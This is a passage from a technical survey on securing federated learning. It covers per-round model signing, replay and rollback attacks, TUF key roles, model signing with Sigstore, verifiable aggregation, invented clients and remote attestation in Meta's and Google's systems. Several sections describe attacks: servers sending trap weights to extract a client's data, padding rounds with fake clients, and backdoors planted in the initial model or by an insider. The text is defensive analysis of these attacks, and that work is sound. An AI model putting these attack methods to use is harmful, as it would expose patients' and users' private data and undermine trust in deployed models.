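| Expires | 10:30 |
| Checkpoint | 44,700,000 bytes, hash a91f… |
| Plan | 120,000 bytes, hash 07c3… |

One hospital, which last accepted round 41, receives the delivery at 10:05. At the same time, an attacker who controls a cache sends another hospital the complete, genuine delivery for round 38, which expired at 08:30.

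| Check | Round 42 | Replayed round 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | Valid |
| Model and version | Correct | Correct |
| Round later than 41? | Yes | No |
| Still valid at 10:05? | Yes | No |
| Files match their hashes? | Yes | Yes |
| Result | The hospital trains | The hospital rejects it |

The attacker can't get the old delivery accepted by changing its round number from 38 to 43, because the signature covers that number. They also can't combine the round 42 manifest with the round 38 checkpoint, because the hash wouldn't match.

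A phone has fewer defences. In Google's system it keeps nothing from earlier rounds, so it can't compare a new round with the last one and has to rely on the expiry time. If an attacker replays the model from round 41 while that round's manifest is still valid, the phone accepts it. Short expiry times give the attacker less time, but they also shut out slow phones and phones whose clocks are wrong. An app could store just the highest round number it has seen, although this helps little if the phone joins only once.

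Alternatively, the client can send a random number with its request and require the server to authenticate its reply together with that number. An old reply would contain the wrong number. Samuel and colleagues describe a Google protocol that proves the freshness of an update with a single request and response, even over an unencrypted connection. This approach requires the server to keep a key online to answer each request.

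### Separate keys for separate jobs

The scheme described so far relies on one signing key, and whoever steals it can sign any model. In August 2008 intruders broke into the machine that signed packages for Fedora, a popular version of Linux. The key had a passphrase, but staff typed it in on that machine, so the intruders could have recorded it. At about the same time, intruders at Red Hat got several malicious versions of a remote-login program signed. Red Hat believed that the key was safe in special hardware, but the signatures on the malicious versions were still valid. For this reason Samuel and colleagues treat being able to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key. Neither Fedora nor Red Hat had a secure way to tell users' computers to stop trusting the old key.

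The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for software updates that builds on the Tor Project's updater, plans for such thefts. It divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

- The *root* role lists the keys that every role may use, including its own. Devices receive the first root file with the app.
- The *targets* role lists the files that devices may install, with their sizes and hashes.
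- The *snapshot* role lists the current version of every targets file, which stops an attacker from mixing old and new ones.
- The *timestamp* role signs a short-lived note that identifies the latest snapshot.

A device starts with the root file, then checks the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets file and finally the model. At each step it rejects expired files and version numbers lower than those it has already seen. The timestamp expires soonest, and an automated process keeps renewing it. An attacker who withholds new versions can therefore keep a device on an old one without detection only until the timestamp expires. The device still can't get the update if the attacker blocks every source.

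The next table follows Samuel and colleagues' analysis of what stolen keys allow, if the attacker can also answer the device's requests.

| Stolen roles | Install a malicious file? | Hide newer versions? | Mix versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | For a limited time | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | For a limited time | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | For a limited time | Yes |
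| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The row for the targets role slightly understates the risk in practice. Many operators let software sign the timestamp and snapshot automatically. If a thief with the targets keys can also upload files to the operator's repository, that software may sign everything else the thief needs. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that the targets role then has nearly full responsibility for what devices install.

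Roles can also require several signatures. With a *threshold* of three out of five, a thief with two keys cannot sign for the role, and the operator can lose two keys and still sign. If each key had an independent 10% chance of theft, the chance of three or more being stolen would be about 0.9%. But thefts are rarely independent, and five keys kept in the same building, or on five laptops with the same software, give much less protection than this.

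To replace a stolen key, the root role signs a new root file without it. If the root keys change, the new file needs enough signatures from the old keys to meet the old threshold and enough from the new keys to meet the new one. For example, if the first root file requires two signatures and the second requires three, at least two of the old keys and three of the new ones must sign the second. A phone that has been offline for a year downloads each root file it missed and checks them in order. This process can't fix the problem if thieves get enough root keys to reach the threshold. The operator then has to reach devices some other way, and TUF's advice is to assume that the attacker has already taken over those devices.

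An attacker with stolen signing keys can also sign a very high version number, so that devices reject every genuine update as outdated. Devices that use TUF delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files when the root role replaces the corresponding keys, which lets them accept normal version numbers again. A federation that checks round numbers would need a similar reset.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular re-signing by far the most controversial part of the design, because it addresses a narrow threat. Doubts about whether it is worth the trouble carry less weight during federated training, where the operator produces a new model every few minutes anyway.

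### OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

TUF works for files of any kind. The standard made specifically for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest of file hashes covered by a single signature. These are stored in a separate file, so the model's format doesn't have to change. Signers can use ordinary keys, company certificates or Sigstore.

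Sigstore is a signing service that spares developers from guarding a long-lived key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a training program or developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The certificate and signature go into a public *transparency log*. Users can still check the model after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

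A transparency log only accepts additions. It hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single root hash remains. The log operator can't change an old entry without changing the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the user recomputes the root. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, so with 32-byte hashes the proof is less than a kilobyte.

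A dishonest log operator could still show one root to the victim and another to everyone else. Independent witnesses can prevent this by comparing the roots they see and signing the ones that agree. If a thief signs a model in a company's name, the log entry is public, but the company learns of it only if it searches for its own name, so Sigstore tells signers to monitor the log. Some devices may already have run the model by the time the company finds the entry, so a log is better at deterring attacks and providing evidence of them than at preventing them.

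Adoption has grown unevenly. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog with OMS since March 2025, and CoSAI describes NGC as the first major model hub to do so. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, reports that Google is prototyping signatures for models on its Kaggle hub. Sigstore is already common for ordinary software. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) finds it in use for Java and Python packages and for Kubernetes, although users reported persistent difficulties. The model-signing tool is less mature. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, from October 2025, still has alpha status in its package listing.

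OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) shows who signed a model and that nobody has changed it since, but its basic manifest doesn't make a device reject an older signed version. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. That is fair if every client checks the signature, but the distributor can still deliver an older signed model. An operator can prevent this by putting the OMS-signed model in a repository that uses The Update Framework (TUF), or by adding its own version and expiry checks.

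Secondly, people often run a different file from the one the publisher signed. Models are usually *quantised* before release to small devices, which means their weights are stored with fewer bits. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points out that a signature on the original weights doesn't determine which quantised file a user should accept. Repeating the conversion to check the file may not work, because another machine can produce different bytes and the GGUF format has no field for the software environment that made the file. An operator who releases a model to phones can avoid the problem by signing the quantised file.

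CoSAI lists federated learning among the technologies that will create new challenges for signing, and leaves the design to future work. *iGRAIL*, a design for hospitals by Das, Banerjee and Mohanty (2026), has the federation check each client update for authorisation, origin, integrity and freshness before aggregating it. The same checks would also suit the global model sent to clients. The paper claims only partial protection against an active attacker between client and server, and acknowledges that these checks can't detect a harmful update from an authorised client.

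### What signing every round would cost

Almost all the computing time goes into hashing, because the signature covers only the short manifest. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL on a processor, depending on the hash function. Signing then took about 9 milliseconds on a graphics processor. These are the main published times:

| Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
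| Falcon-7B, 14 GB | 48 virtual processor cores, hashing in parallel | 1.8 seconds to verify |
| Falcon-7B, 14 GB | 2 virtual processor cores | About 2 minutes to verify |
| GPT2-XL, 1.6 billion parameters | Processor | Up to 26 seconds to hash |
| A typical 100 GB model | Processor | Several minutes to verify |

Sigstore measured the Falcon figures in a single test run of an older version. The smaller machine had only 4 GB of memory, so reading the file from disk may have taken much of the two minutes. The last figure is an estimate from *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025).

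Gan and Ghodsi's system, which runs on graphics processors, was up to 269 times faster than a CPU at computing SHA-3 hashes. With the more common SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special instructions for, it was at most 30 times faster in the main test. The software works only on NVIDIA hardware, so it could help hospitals but not phones.

Hashing and signing take little time for a small model. A phone as fast as the smaller Sigstore machine would hash Gboard's next-word predictor and its plan in about a tenth of a second. The server has to hash the files only once per round for all clients. At Gan and Ghodsi's signing speed, its signatures for 3,000 rounds would take less than half a minute in total.

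Checking takes longer for large language models. A hospital that needs two minutes to check 14 GB every round would notice the delay, although the download and training would probably take longer than the check. If clients freeze most of the model and train only a small part, the server can sign the frozen part once and send only the changing part, with a new manifest, each round.

Requiring human approval makes signing every round impractical. If three people had to approve the model in each of Gboard's 3,000 rounds, they would have to give 9,000 approvals in five days. The finished model would need only three approvals, and they could test it for as long as they liked first. So the server has to sign training rounds automatically, with a key that is always online.

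### When the signer is the attacker

A malicious server that holds the signing key can sign any model. Suppose the operator in the chest-xray example replaces the round 42 checkpoint with trap weights before computing its hash. The signature is valid, the round number and expiry time are correct, and the files match the signed hash. Every hospital therefore accepts the model and returns an update that exposes its patients' data. An intruder who controls the signing server can do the same without seeing the key, as happened at Red Hat.

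Google (2025) recommends model signing and states that users can trust a model if its signature is checked at every step, assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. An insider can break this assumption by damaging the model before it is signed, in which case the signature certifies the damaged model. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's own models.

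Defenders of signing can reply that a good system doesn't depend on one key or one person. The operator can keep the important keys offline, require several people to sign, and publish every signature in a log. An intruder in the training server would then also have to deceive the signers, and would leave a public record.

This reply is fairly strong for the finished model. The signers have time to test it and compare it with its predecessor, and they can come from different teams or organisations. CoSAI recommends signing once at the end of training and again at publication, which would reveal a change made in between. But the signers need to do some independent checking. If all three only confirm that the file came from the training server, they add little, because a file from a compromised server would also pass. The signers may also miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

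The reply is much weaker during training. TUF doesn't allow online keys for any role that devices ultimately trust for the files they install, and automatically signing every round breaks that rule. Adding signers doesn't help if they are programs that approve whatever the server produces. A human signer would do little better in the few minutes between rounds because, with secure aggregation, neither the signer nor a client can work out the right parameters.

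During training, a log can still help clients detect inconsistent models, and it preserves the hash of a malicious model for later investigation. The hash identifies the model only if someone has kept a copy, so a client should save any model it flags as suspicious.

An operator could also split the signing between offline and online keys. Offline keys would sign the parts that rarely change, such as the architecture, the training plan and limits such as the learning rate. They would also authorise an online key to sign parameters for this one model, for a few days at a time. TUF already allows one role to delegate limited trust to another. A thief with the online key couldn't send new training code or sign the finished release, but could still choose the parameters for every round until the authorisation expired, which is enough for many of the attacks that extract client data.

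## Checking that the model is the true aggregate

A signature shows that the server approved a model, but not that the server calculated it correctly from the previous model and the updates that clients sent. A client can't repeat this calculation, because secure aggregation hides the other clients' updates. *Verifiable aggregation* lets the client check the result without seeing those updates.

In the usual scheme, each client computes a short tag from its update. The server adds up the updates, combines the tags, and returns both. Before training on the sum, clients check that it matches the combined tag. This works only if combining the tags of several updates gives the tag of their sum.

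Suppose three clients have the updates (1, 2), (0, 4) and (2, −2), and share a vector V = (3, 5). Each client's tag is the inner product of its update with V. The tags are 13, 20 and −4, which add up to 29. The true sum of the updates is (3, 4), and its inner product with V is also 29. If the server returns (4, 4) instead, the clients get 32 and reject it. But a server that knows V can return (8, 1), which is wrong but still gives 29. The clients must therefore keep V secret, or choose it after the server has committed to an answer.

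*VerifyNet* and *VeriFL*, which *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) lists among the early designs, used homomorphic hashes as tags. With these, anyone can compute the hash of a sum from the hashes of its parts. *LightVeriFL* later reduced the work for clients by checking several rounds in one batch. Batching delays the check, which is a weakness during training because a malicious model can extract a client's data in a single round, before the check.

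### Who applies the sum to the model

Pasquini and colleagues point out that verifying the sum is meaningless if the server alone applies it to the parameters. Suppose the average gradient should move a parameter from 1.00 to 0.94. A malicious server can prove that the average is correct and still send clients the value 0.20. A client that doesn't know the previous value can't detect the change.

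Clients can prevent this by applying the verified sum themselves, which is easy for a hospital that kept the last model. A phone that joins late doesn't have that model, so it would need the initial model and every sum since then, about 17 gigabytes for the 3,000 rounds of Gboard's next-word predictor. If clients upload whole models instead of changes, the verified average is already the next model, and the phone needs only the latest average. But the phone must then be able to check the proof from a round it didn't join, using only public information. It also has to trust that earlier clients checked the models they started from.

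Alternatively, the proof can cover the new parameters as well as the sum. This also helps if the server uses an optimiser such as FedAdam, which keeps running averages between rounds. If the server adds noise for differential privacy, the result no longer equals the sum and an exact check fails. Either clients have to add the noise before they compute their tags, or the proof has to cover the noise.

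### Authenticators that the server can add up

Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, use a kind of signature as the tag. The server can add up these *homomorphic authenticators* without knowing any client's secret key, and the result is a valid authenticator for the sum of the updates. The protocol works as follows:

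1. Before training, a trusted party generates public parameters and can then go offline. Each client creates a key pair and publishes its verification key on a public bulletin board.
2. In each round, the client arranges its update in columns, for example ten columns of 100,000 parameters. It masks every number for secure aggregation and computes one authenticator for each unmasked column.
3. The server adds up the masked updates, so that the masks cancel, and combines the authenticators for each column. It sends the results to all clients.
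4. Each client checks every column against its authenticator and the published keys of the participants. If all columns pass, the client divides the sums by the number of participants and updates its own model. Otherwise it rejects the round.

This design answers Pasquini and colleagues' objection because clients do the last step themselves. A server that adds an error to the sum would need an authenticator for the wrong total, which it can't make without the clients' secret keys. For formal proofs, Bottoni and colleagues rely on earlier work on the two schemes they combine.

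As printed, the algorithm computes each authenticator from only the secret key and the update. An implementation has to include the round number too, because otherwise the server could replay an old sum with its old authenticators and pass every check.

For a model with a million parameters, a client needed 2.8 seconds on average to compute its authenticators and about 10 milliseconds to verify the result. The server combined the authenticators of 1,000 clients in about 15 milliseconds. These times come from a machine with 32 virtual processor cores and exclude the masking, so a phone would take longer. Ten columns add only 2.8 kilobytes in each direction.

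The method works with whole numbers, so clients have to round their parameters. Rounding to four decimal places gave the same accuracy as ordinary training, but rounding to two lowered accuracy on CIFAR images from 79% to 10%.

### Several aggregators that check each other

An operator can also replace the single server with a group of aggregators that sign a model only after checking it. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) combines the aggregators' approvals into a *threshold signature*, a single signature that the group can produce only if enough members approve the same message.

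The design tolerates malicious aggregators as long as they make up less than a third of the group. If one of four may be malicious, a signature needs three approvals, at least two of which come from honest aggregators. The same rule prevents a malicious aggregator from getting two different sums approved for the same clients. Any two sets of three aggregators share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest and will refuse to approve a second sum.

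A round has four steps:

1. The client receives a model, checks its threshold signature and trains.
2. It limits the size of its update, adds a share of the noise for differential privacy, and masks the result. It sends the masked update to one aggregator, the coordinator for its group of clients, along with commitments and encrypted pieces of the mask for all aggregators.
3. The coordinator selects a fixed number of updates. The other aggregators add up their pieces of those clients' masks and sign the combined commitments. The coordinator can then unmask the group's total, but no single update.
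4. The coordinators exchange their totals. Each one computes a new model from them and asks the others to check and sign it.

A *commitment* ties a client to a value without revealing it. Here the commitments let aggregators detect when one of them changes the numbers. The client only has to verify one signature.

That signature covers the new model, so the design can meet Pasquini and colleagues' objection even though clients don't apply the sum. The signers then have to know which earlier model the coordinator started from. This isn't trivial, because the coordinators don't wait for every total and can have slightly different models in the same round. For the same reason, a valid signature doesn't rule out model inconsistency.

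Clients must trust that more than two thirds of the aggregators are honest. This is plausible if independent organisations run them, but much less plausible if one company runs them all, since a single intruder might then control the whole group. The design also assumes that clients follow the protocol, although up to a quarter of them may crash.

The main performance tests used 1,000 simulated clients and 25,000 parameters, with 32 updates in each group's total. Each client shares a short mask of 410 to 710 numbers and expands it to the length of the update. With seven aggregators, a client therefore sends at most about 5,000 extra numbers, plus the commitments. A client's work does not grow with the number of clients. Del Pozzo and colleagues report that the cryptography took about a tenth as long as training once clients held more data. In their tests, training on 2,000 images took 1.7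 seconds. However, the masking work grows with the size of the model, and Gboard's predictor has 56 times as many parameters as the one in the main tests.

### Hiding the global model from the server

In the EIFL protocol, clients compute the global model themselves and the server never sees it. Liao and colleagues have commercial federations in mind, where companies may not want whoever runs the server to get a copy of the model they trained. The protocol adds these steps to ordinary secure aggregation:

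1. Clients exchange public keys through the server. They then send each other encrypted pieces of the secrets behind their masks, together with a key for later messages.
2. Each client masks and signs its trained model. The server adds up the masked models and returns the total, which is still masked.
3. Each client hashes this total and expands the hash into a random vector V. It computes the inner product of V with its own unmasked model, masks and signs the resulting number, and sends it to the others through the server.
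4. Clients exchange the information they need to remove the masks. The server forwards these messages but can't read them.
5. Each client unmasks the total to get g, the sum of the models, and unmasks the sum of the inner products. It accepts g only if V · g equals that sum.

V depends on the server's answer, so a server that changes the total also changes V. It can't look at V and then design a wrong total that fits, as in the example with (8, 1), so clients don't have to keep V secret. In an older design, VERSA, all clients share a secret vector, and a server that learns it may be able to forge results.

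A forger would not have to search through all possible vectors, as Liao and colleagues argue. The server knows the true masked total and can compute V for any false one, so it can test forgeries privately before sending anything. If the inner product can take R different values, roughly one forgery in R will pass. About four billion attempts would be enough with 32-bit numbers, but the search would be hopeless with 128-bit numbers. Liao and colleagues report about 80 bytes of traffic per client for the number and its signature. Signatures of this type usually take 64 bytes, which leaves 16 bytes, enough for a 128-bit number.

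With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, each EIFL client needed about 8.8 seconds of computing time per round, almost all of it for masking and unmasking. Verification took less than 0.2 seconds, and hiding the model took about 4 milliseconds. VCD-FL, an older design that also hides the model, needed 31 seconds to hide it. Each EIFL client exchanged less than a megabyte in total, including 8 kilobytes of verification data, whose size does not depend on the size of the model.

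The protocol suits hospitals or companies much better than phones. Computing time grew almost in proportion to both the size of the model and the number of clients. If that continued, Gboard's predictor would take about two minutes per round with 100 clients and more than two hours with 6,500. The prototype is in Python, so faster code would help, but proof from trusted hardware looks more practical for rounds of that size.

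EIFL also rounds parameters to 16 bits. In tests on three image datasets, accuracy was 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points lower than with FedAvg, and training took 7% to 11% more rounds.

### Proving that the server removed outliers

All three designs verify a plain sum or average, so they accept a correct sum even if it includes poisoned updates. A server that filters out suspicious updates has to prove that it chose fairly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) does this with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement about secret values is true without revealing those values.

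Each client publishes a commitment to every parameter of its trained model. The server compares each model with the average of all the models by *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It leaves out models whose similarity falls below a threshold and averages the rest. It then proves that it computed the similarities correctly, applied the threshold to every client, and averaged the right models. The proof doesn't reveal which models the server rejected, or how many, so attackers can't use it to learn how close they came to the threshold.

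The commitments work because they add up. A commitment to the number m has the form

C = m · G + o · H

where G and H are public elements of a mathematical group and o is a random number that hides m. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers. Comparisons and divisions are much harder to prove, so Lesaignoux and colleagues avoid both where they can. For example, they square both sides of the similarity test so that they don't have to prove a square root.

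They report an average accuracy loss below 4% under several poisoning attacks, and proofs that take minutes to generate and verify at the scale they tested. That could be acceptable when the clients are a few hospitals, but not when rounds last two or three minutes. The commitments are also large. At a typical 32 bytes each, those for Gboard's predictor would take up about 45 megabytes per client.

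The bigger drawback is the loss of privacy, because the server has to see every client's model in plain form to compare them. The filter can also exclude honest clients, and a hospital with unusual patients would probably be among the first excluded. If the threshold is the average similarity, a round without attackers can still lose up to half of its clients, so Lesaignoux and colleagues add an optional test for whether to exclude anyone.

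| Design | Main trust assumption | What the client checks | Who applies the sum | Largest reported test of the checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottoni and colleagues | Honest setup; genuine client keys | Sum against combined authenticators | Each client | 2.8 seconds to authenticate 1 million parameters |
| Del Pozzo and colleagues | More than two thirds of aggregators honest | One threshold signature | Aggregators, who sign the result | 1,000 clients, 25,000 parameters |
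| Liao and colleagues | Clients follow the protocol and don't help the server | Inner product of the sum | Each client | Under 0.2 seconds for 100 clients and 100,000 parameters |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | At least half of clients honest; server may read their models | Zero-knowledge proofs of filtering and averaging | Server, which proves the average of whole models | Minutes |

### Missing and invented clients

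A proof of the sum shows only that the server correctly added the updates from the clients on its list. The server can leave out a hospital and claim that the hospital disconnected, and the sum of the remaining updates will still be correct. The hospital may notice that its name is missing, but the other clients can't tell whether the server is lying.

Lesaignoux and colleagues deal with this through a public board that nobody can edit afterwards. Verifiers reject any proof that omits a valid submission made before the deadline. In Del Pozzo and colleagues' design, a public formula randomly assigns clients to coordinators in each round. Coordinators must favour the clients they have included least often, and the other aggregators refuse to help a coordinator whose choices become too uneven.

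Their experiments show that the choice of clients can greatly affect accuracy even when the aggregator sums the updates correctly. In one test with 1,500 clients, the faster half held only the digits 0 to 4 and the slower half only 5 to 9. When the aggregator used whichever updates arrived first, accuracy stayed near 50%. With the rule for balanced selection, it reached 98%.

Genuine disconnections also make verification harder. Bottoni and colleagues mention support for them only as a possible extension. In EIFL, if a client disappears after uploading its model but before sending its inner product, every other client has to download the missing client's full masked model and subtract it from the total. In Del Pozzo and colleagues' scheme, clients send everything they need to at once, so they can disconnect straight afterwards.

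Invented clients are more dangerous than missing ones. Suppose ten real hospitals take part, and the server registers another 90 that don't exist. A parameter is currently 0.40, the real hospitals return about 0.38, and the server wants it to be 5.00. If each invented hospital returns 5.51, the average is

(10 · 0.38 + 90 · 5.51) / 100 ≈ 5.00

The server can honestly prove this average even though it has regained almost full control of the model, including the ability to insert trap weights. It can also subtract the invented updates from the sum, so secure aggregation hides each real hospital's update among only ten.

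In EIFL, the server can learn the global model by adding one fake client. Clients send their message keys to every participant, and in the published protocol they get each other's public keys from the server, so the fake client would receive the keys the server needs.

A bulletin board solves this only if someone other than the server decides who may register. Ten hospitals can exchange keys in person or through an organisation they all trust, but for millions of phones, the registrar needs evidence that each key belongs to a real and separate device. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest *group signatures*, which show that a signer is a registered member without revealing which one. A suitable version also exposes anyone who submits twice in the same round, but the scheme still relies on the manager who admits members.

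### The first model

Every proof of aggregation starts from an earlier model, so the initial model needs separate protection. In Del Pozzo and colleagues' system, the aggregators send it without any proof. If the initial model contains a backdoor, all later models can be true aggregates and still contain the backdoor, as in Li, Wang and colleagues' experiments.

*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) claims to verify initialisation as well as aggregation by having two servers check each other, while hiding the global model from both. Two-server designs generally depend on the servers not colluding, which *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* calls a strong assumption.

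If training starts from random parameters, clients can each generate the same initial model from an agreed public random number that nobody could predict or choose, instead of getting the model from the server. This rules out a planted backdoor, although Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's results show that even ordinary random weights can leak training data. A pre-trained model can't be generated this way, so clients have to rely on a signature from someone who has tested it independently.

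## Remote attestation of servers and devices

Cryptographic proofs of aggregation are still too slow or too large for rounds with thousands of phones. *Remote attestation* needs much less computation. A processor signs a statement identifying the program a server is running, so clients can rely on that program instead of checking each result. A server can also use attestation to learn what a device is running before sending it a model.

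### How a client checks a server's program

Suppose a hospital wants to send its update only to a server that runs a particular aggregation program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The exchange goes like this:

1. The hospital sends the server a random number, the *challenge*.
2. The server's processor hashes the software that it loads into the TEE. The result is the *measurement*.
3. The program in the TEE creates a pair of encryption keys. The processor then signs a report, often called a *quote*, that contains the measurement, the challenge and a hash of the program's public key.
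4. The hospital checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the processor's manufacturer.
5. It checks that the report contains its own challenge, that the measurement has the expected value, and that the processor's firmware is recent enough.
6. It encrypts its update with the program's public key and uploads it.

The attestation report has to include the public key. Otherwise, the operator could forward a genuine report from an honest machine along with the operator's own key, and then read the upload.

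Certificate chains differ between manufacturers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for protecting whole virtual machines, describes a chain with three levels. AMD's root key certifies a key for each processor family, which certifies a key for each chip. The chip derives its key from secrets that AMD fused into the silicon and from its firmware version, so two chips never share a key.

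The processor measures only the first software that starts. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google extends the measurement to later layers. A firmware program short enough for one expert to review hashes the next layer before starting it, and each later layer does the same, up to the application. If the operator adds a line to the application that logs every update, the application's hash changes and clients stop sending updates.

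Google's design uses expiry times instead of a challenge because phones may get the report from a cache. The program in the TEE gives each encryption key an issue time and an expiry time, and phones don't use a key outside that period. The operator gains little by replaying an old report, because only the attested program ever held the matching secret key.

### Why the expected value has to match public code

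A measurement such as 52c9… only identifies a file. If the operator both writes the program and supplies the expected value, a program that sends the operator a copy of every update passes the check. Clients therefore need a value that outsiders can match to source code they have read.

This requires a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the published code gets the same bytes. Ordinary builds often differ because the compiler inserts the time or the names of local folders. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes federated learning for agriculture in which the measurement is compared with a hash of the open-source program.

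The client also needs a trustworthy source for the expected value. An app can contain the hash, but then the operator can't fix a bug on the server without updating every app. If the operator publishes its programs in a transparency log, the app can accept any program listed there. Eichner and colleagues also describe phones that record each report they accept, so that an owner can repeat the checks by hand. But an auditor would have to examine every phone to find all the accepted programs, whereas a log lists them in one place.

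### Papaya and the unchecked download

*Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's system for asynchronous federated learning, which was tested on nearly 100 million Android phones. The system uses a TEE based on Intel's SGX for secure aggregation. Moving 1,000 whole updates of 20 megabytes each into the TEE would take about 6.5 seconds, so each phone instead masks its update and sends the TEE only the 16-byte seed of the mask. The ordinary server adds up the masked updates, and the TEE supplies the combined mask once enough phones have contributed.

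Before sending the seed, the phone checks that a genuine TEE produced the report and that the program's hash matches the published one. It also checks the protocol's settings, including the length of the update and the minimum number of contributors, and confirms that the message for setting up a shared key came from that TEE.

None of these protections cover the model. The phone downloads the parameters, training code and configuration from a content delivery network and finishes training before the server sends the settings for secure aggregation, so any malicious training code would already have run. The TEE never handles the model either, because the ordinary server removes the combined mask and computes the next version.

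A server could therefore send every phone but one a model that yields zero gradients, and a genuine TEE would help it recover the remaining phone's update. Requiring a minimum number of contributors doesn't prevent this, because the phones with zero gradients still count towards the minimum. Huba and colleagues left differential privacy to future work.

They describe how Meta could publish the TEE's code and log each new version. But Eichner and colleagues write that Papaya does not provide external verifiability. Huba is an author of both papers, so Meta had probably not fully deployed the publication scheme.

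*Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes a later Meta system inspired by Papaya. The system collects statistics and would be a poor fit for training, but it protects phones better from what they download. A phone rejects any query whose privacy settings fall short of limits stored on the phone. It can also use its own random numbers to decide whether to take part. A training client could apply similar limits to the training plan, such as limits on the learning rate or the number of passes over the data.

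### What a phone verifies in Google's system

In the 2024 design, a long-lived program in a TEE, the *ledger*, holds the keys to everything that phones upload. Before uploading, a phone makes two checks:

- It verifies the ledger's report, including the hashes of the firmware, the operating system's kernel and the application, and that this application produced the encryption key.
- It verifies the *access policy*, a list of the programs that may process the data and how often each may do so.

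In one example, the policy allows one program to select certain entries and another to add them up with differential privacy at ε ≤ 1. Each program may read the data once. The phone ties its data to the policy when encrypting it, and the ledger gives decryption keys only to programs that the policy names.

Eichner and colleagues keep on-device training as one use of this design. The server still sends each new model to phones, and neither check covers that model. But the attested programs can limit the damage from an altered model by clipping each update and adding noise before they release anything. A server that sends trap weights then gets only the noisy result.

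Eichner and colleagues require this guarantee to hold for a phone even if every other participant is fake, so it should also hold when the server silences all the others. With a noise multiplier of 5 in the simple scheme described earlier, the noise in each parameter is typically five times the maximum length of the target's whole update. Daly and colleagues used a multiplier of 5.16 for an English keyboard model, although their method correlates the noise between rounds.

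The latest version of the design trains on servers instead of phones and uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. A phone checks that the public log contains both the key service's software and the access policy. The policy includes the full text of the Python training program, the expected hashes for the main and worker machines, from the firmware up to the application, and the oldest acceptable firmware versions. The program can enforce a privacy limit, which is ρ = 0.58 in the published example.

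In Google's older system, a phone's owner could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on the phone but could not verify what the server did. The new system also reaches more people. For a Japanese model, the older system used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. So far it has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, and Daly and colleagues expect larger ones to need TEEs that can use graphics processors.

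Phones in this system can't receive trap weights during training, but the operator could still change the finished model before sending it to them, because the attested program releases it to the operator unencrypted. The operator can also load starting weights after the TEE has produced its report, so a backdoor in those weights would not change any measurement.

| System | What the phone checks | When | Model sent to the phone |
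|---|---|---|---|
| Papaya | TEE program, aggregation settings, key exchange | After training, before upload | Not covered |
| Meta's analytics system | The same, plus the query's privacy settings | Before upload | None; the phone applies its own limits to the query |
| Google, 2024 design with on-device training | Ledger program and access policy | Before upload | Not covered, but attested noise can limit leaks |
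| Google, 2026 | Key service and access policy in a public log | Before upload | None during training; finished model not covered |

Attestation could cover the download too. The attested program would compute each new model and sign it, together with the round number, using a key from its report. A phone would check the report and the signature before training. If a finished model is quantised later, that step would also have to run in an attested program.

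### What a device can prove before it receives a model

When the server verifies a device instead, it sends the challenge and the device returns the report. A valid report shows that the device has genuine hardware and loaded the expected software. The server can then encrypt the model so that only the attested program can decrypt it.

According to Daly and colleagues, Intel's OpenFL framework is designed to run clients inside SGX, both to protect the owner's model from theft and to let the server check which code produced an update before accepting it. Organisations such as hospitals can choose servers that support SGX, but a phone app has to run on the hardware its users already own. Eichner and colleagues write that TEEs are not widely available on devices, and that their code has to run inside other companies' apps, which may be proprietary or impossible to rebuild exactly.

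Attestation could also help against invented clients. If someone other than the server checks the reports, a server that invents 90 hospitals would need 90 genuine chips to produce reports for them. A key unique to each chip would prevent the server from using one chip for many clients, but it would also let the checker recognise the same device in every round.

An attestation report made before the download describes only the software that the device loaded. It doesn't show what data the device will train on or whether an attacker will later exploit a bug in the program. The attested program can also expose the model by passing its parameters to unprotected memory, so some designs hide chosen layers in the device's TEE.

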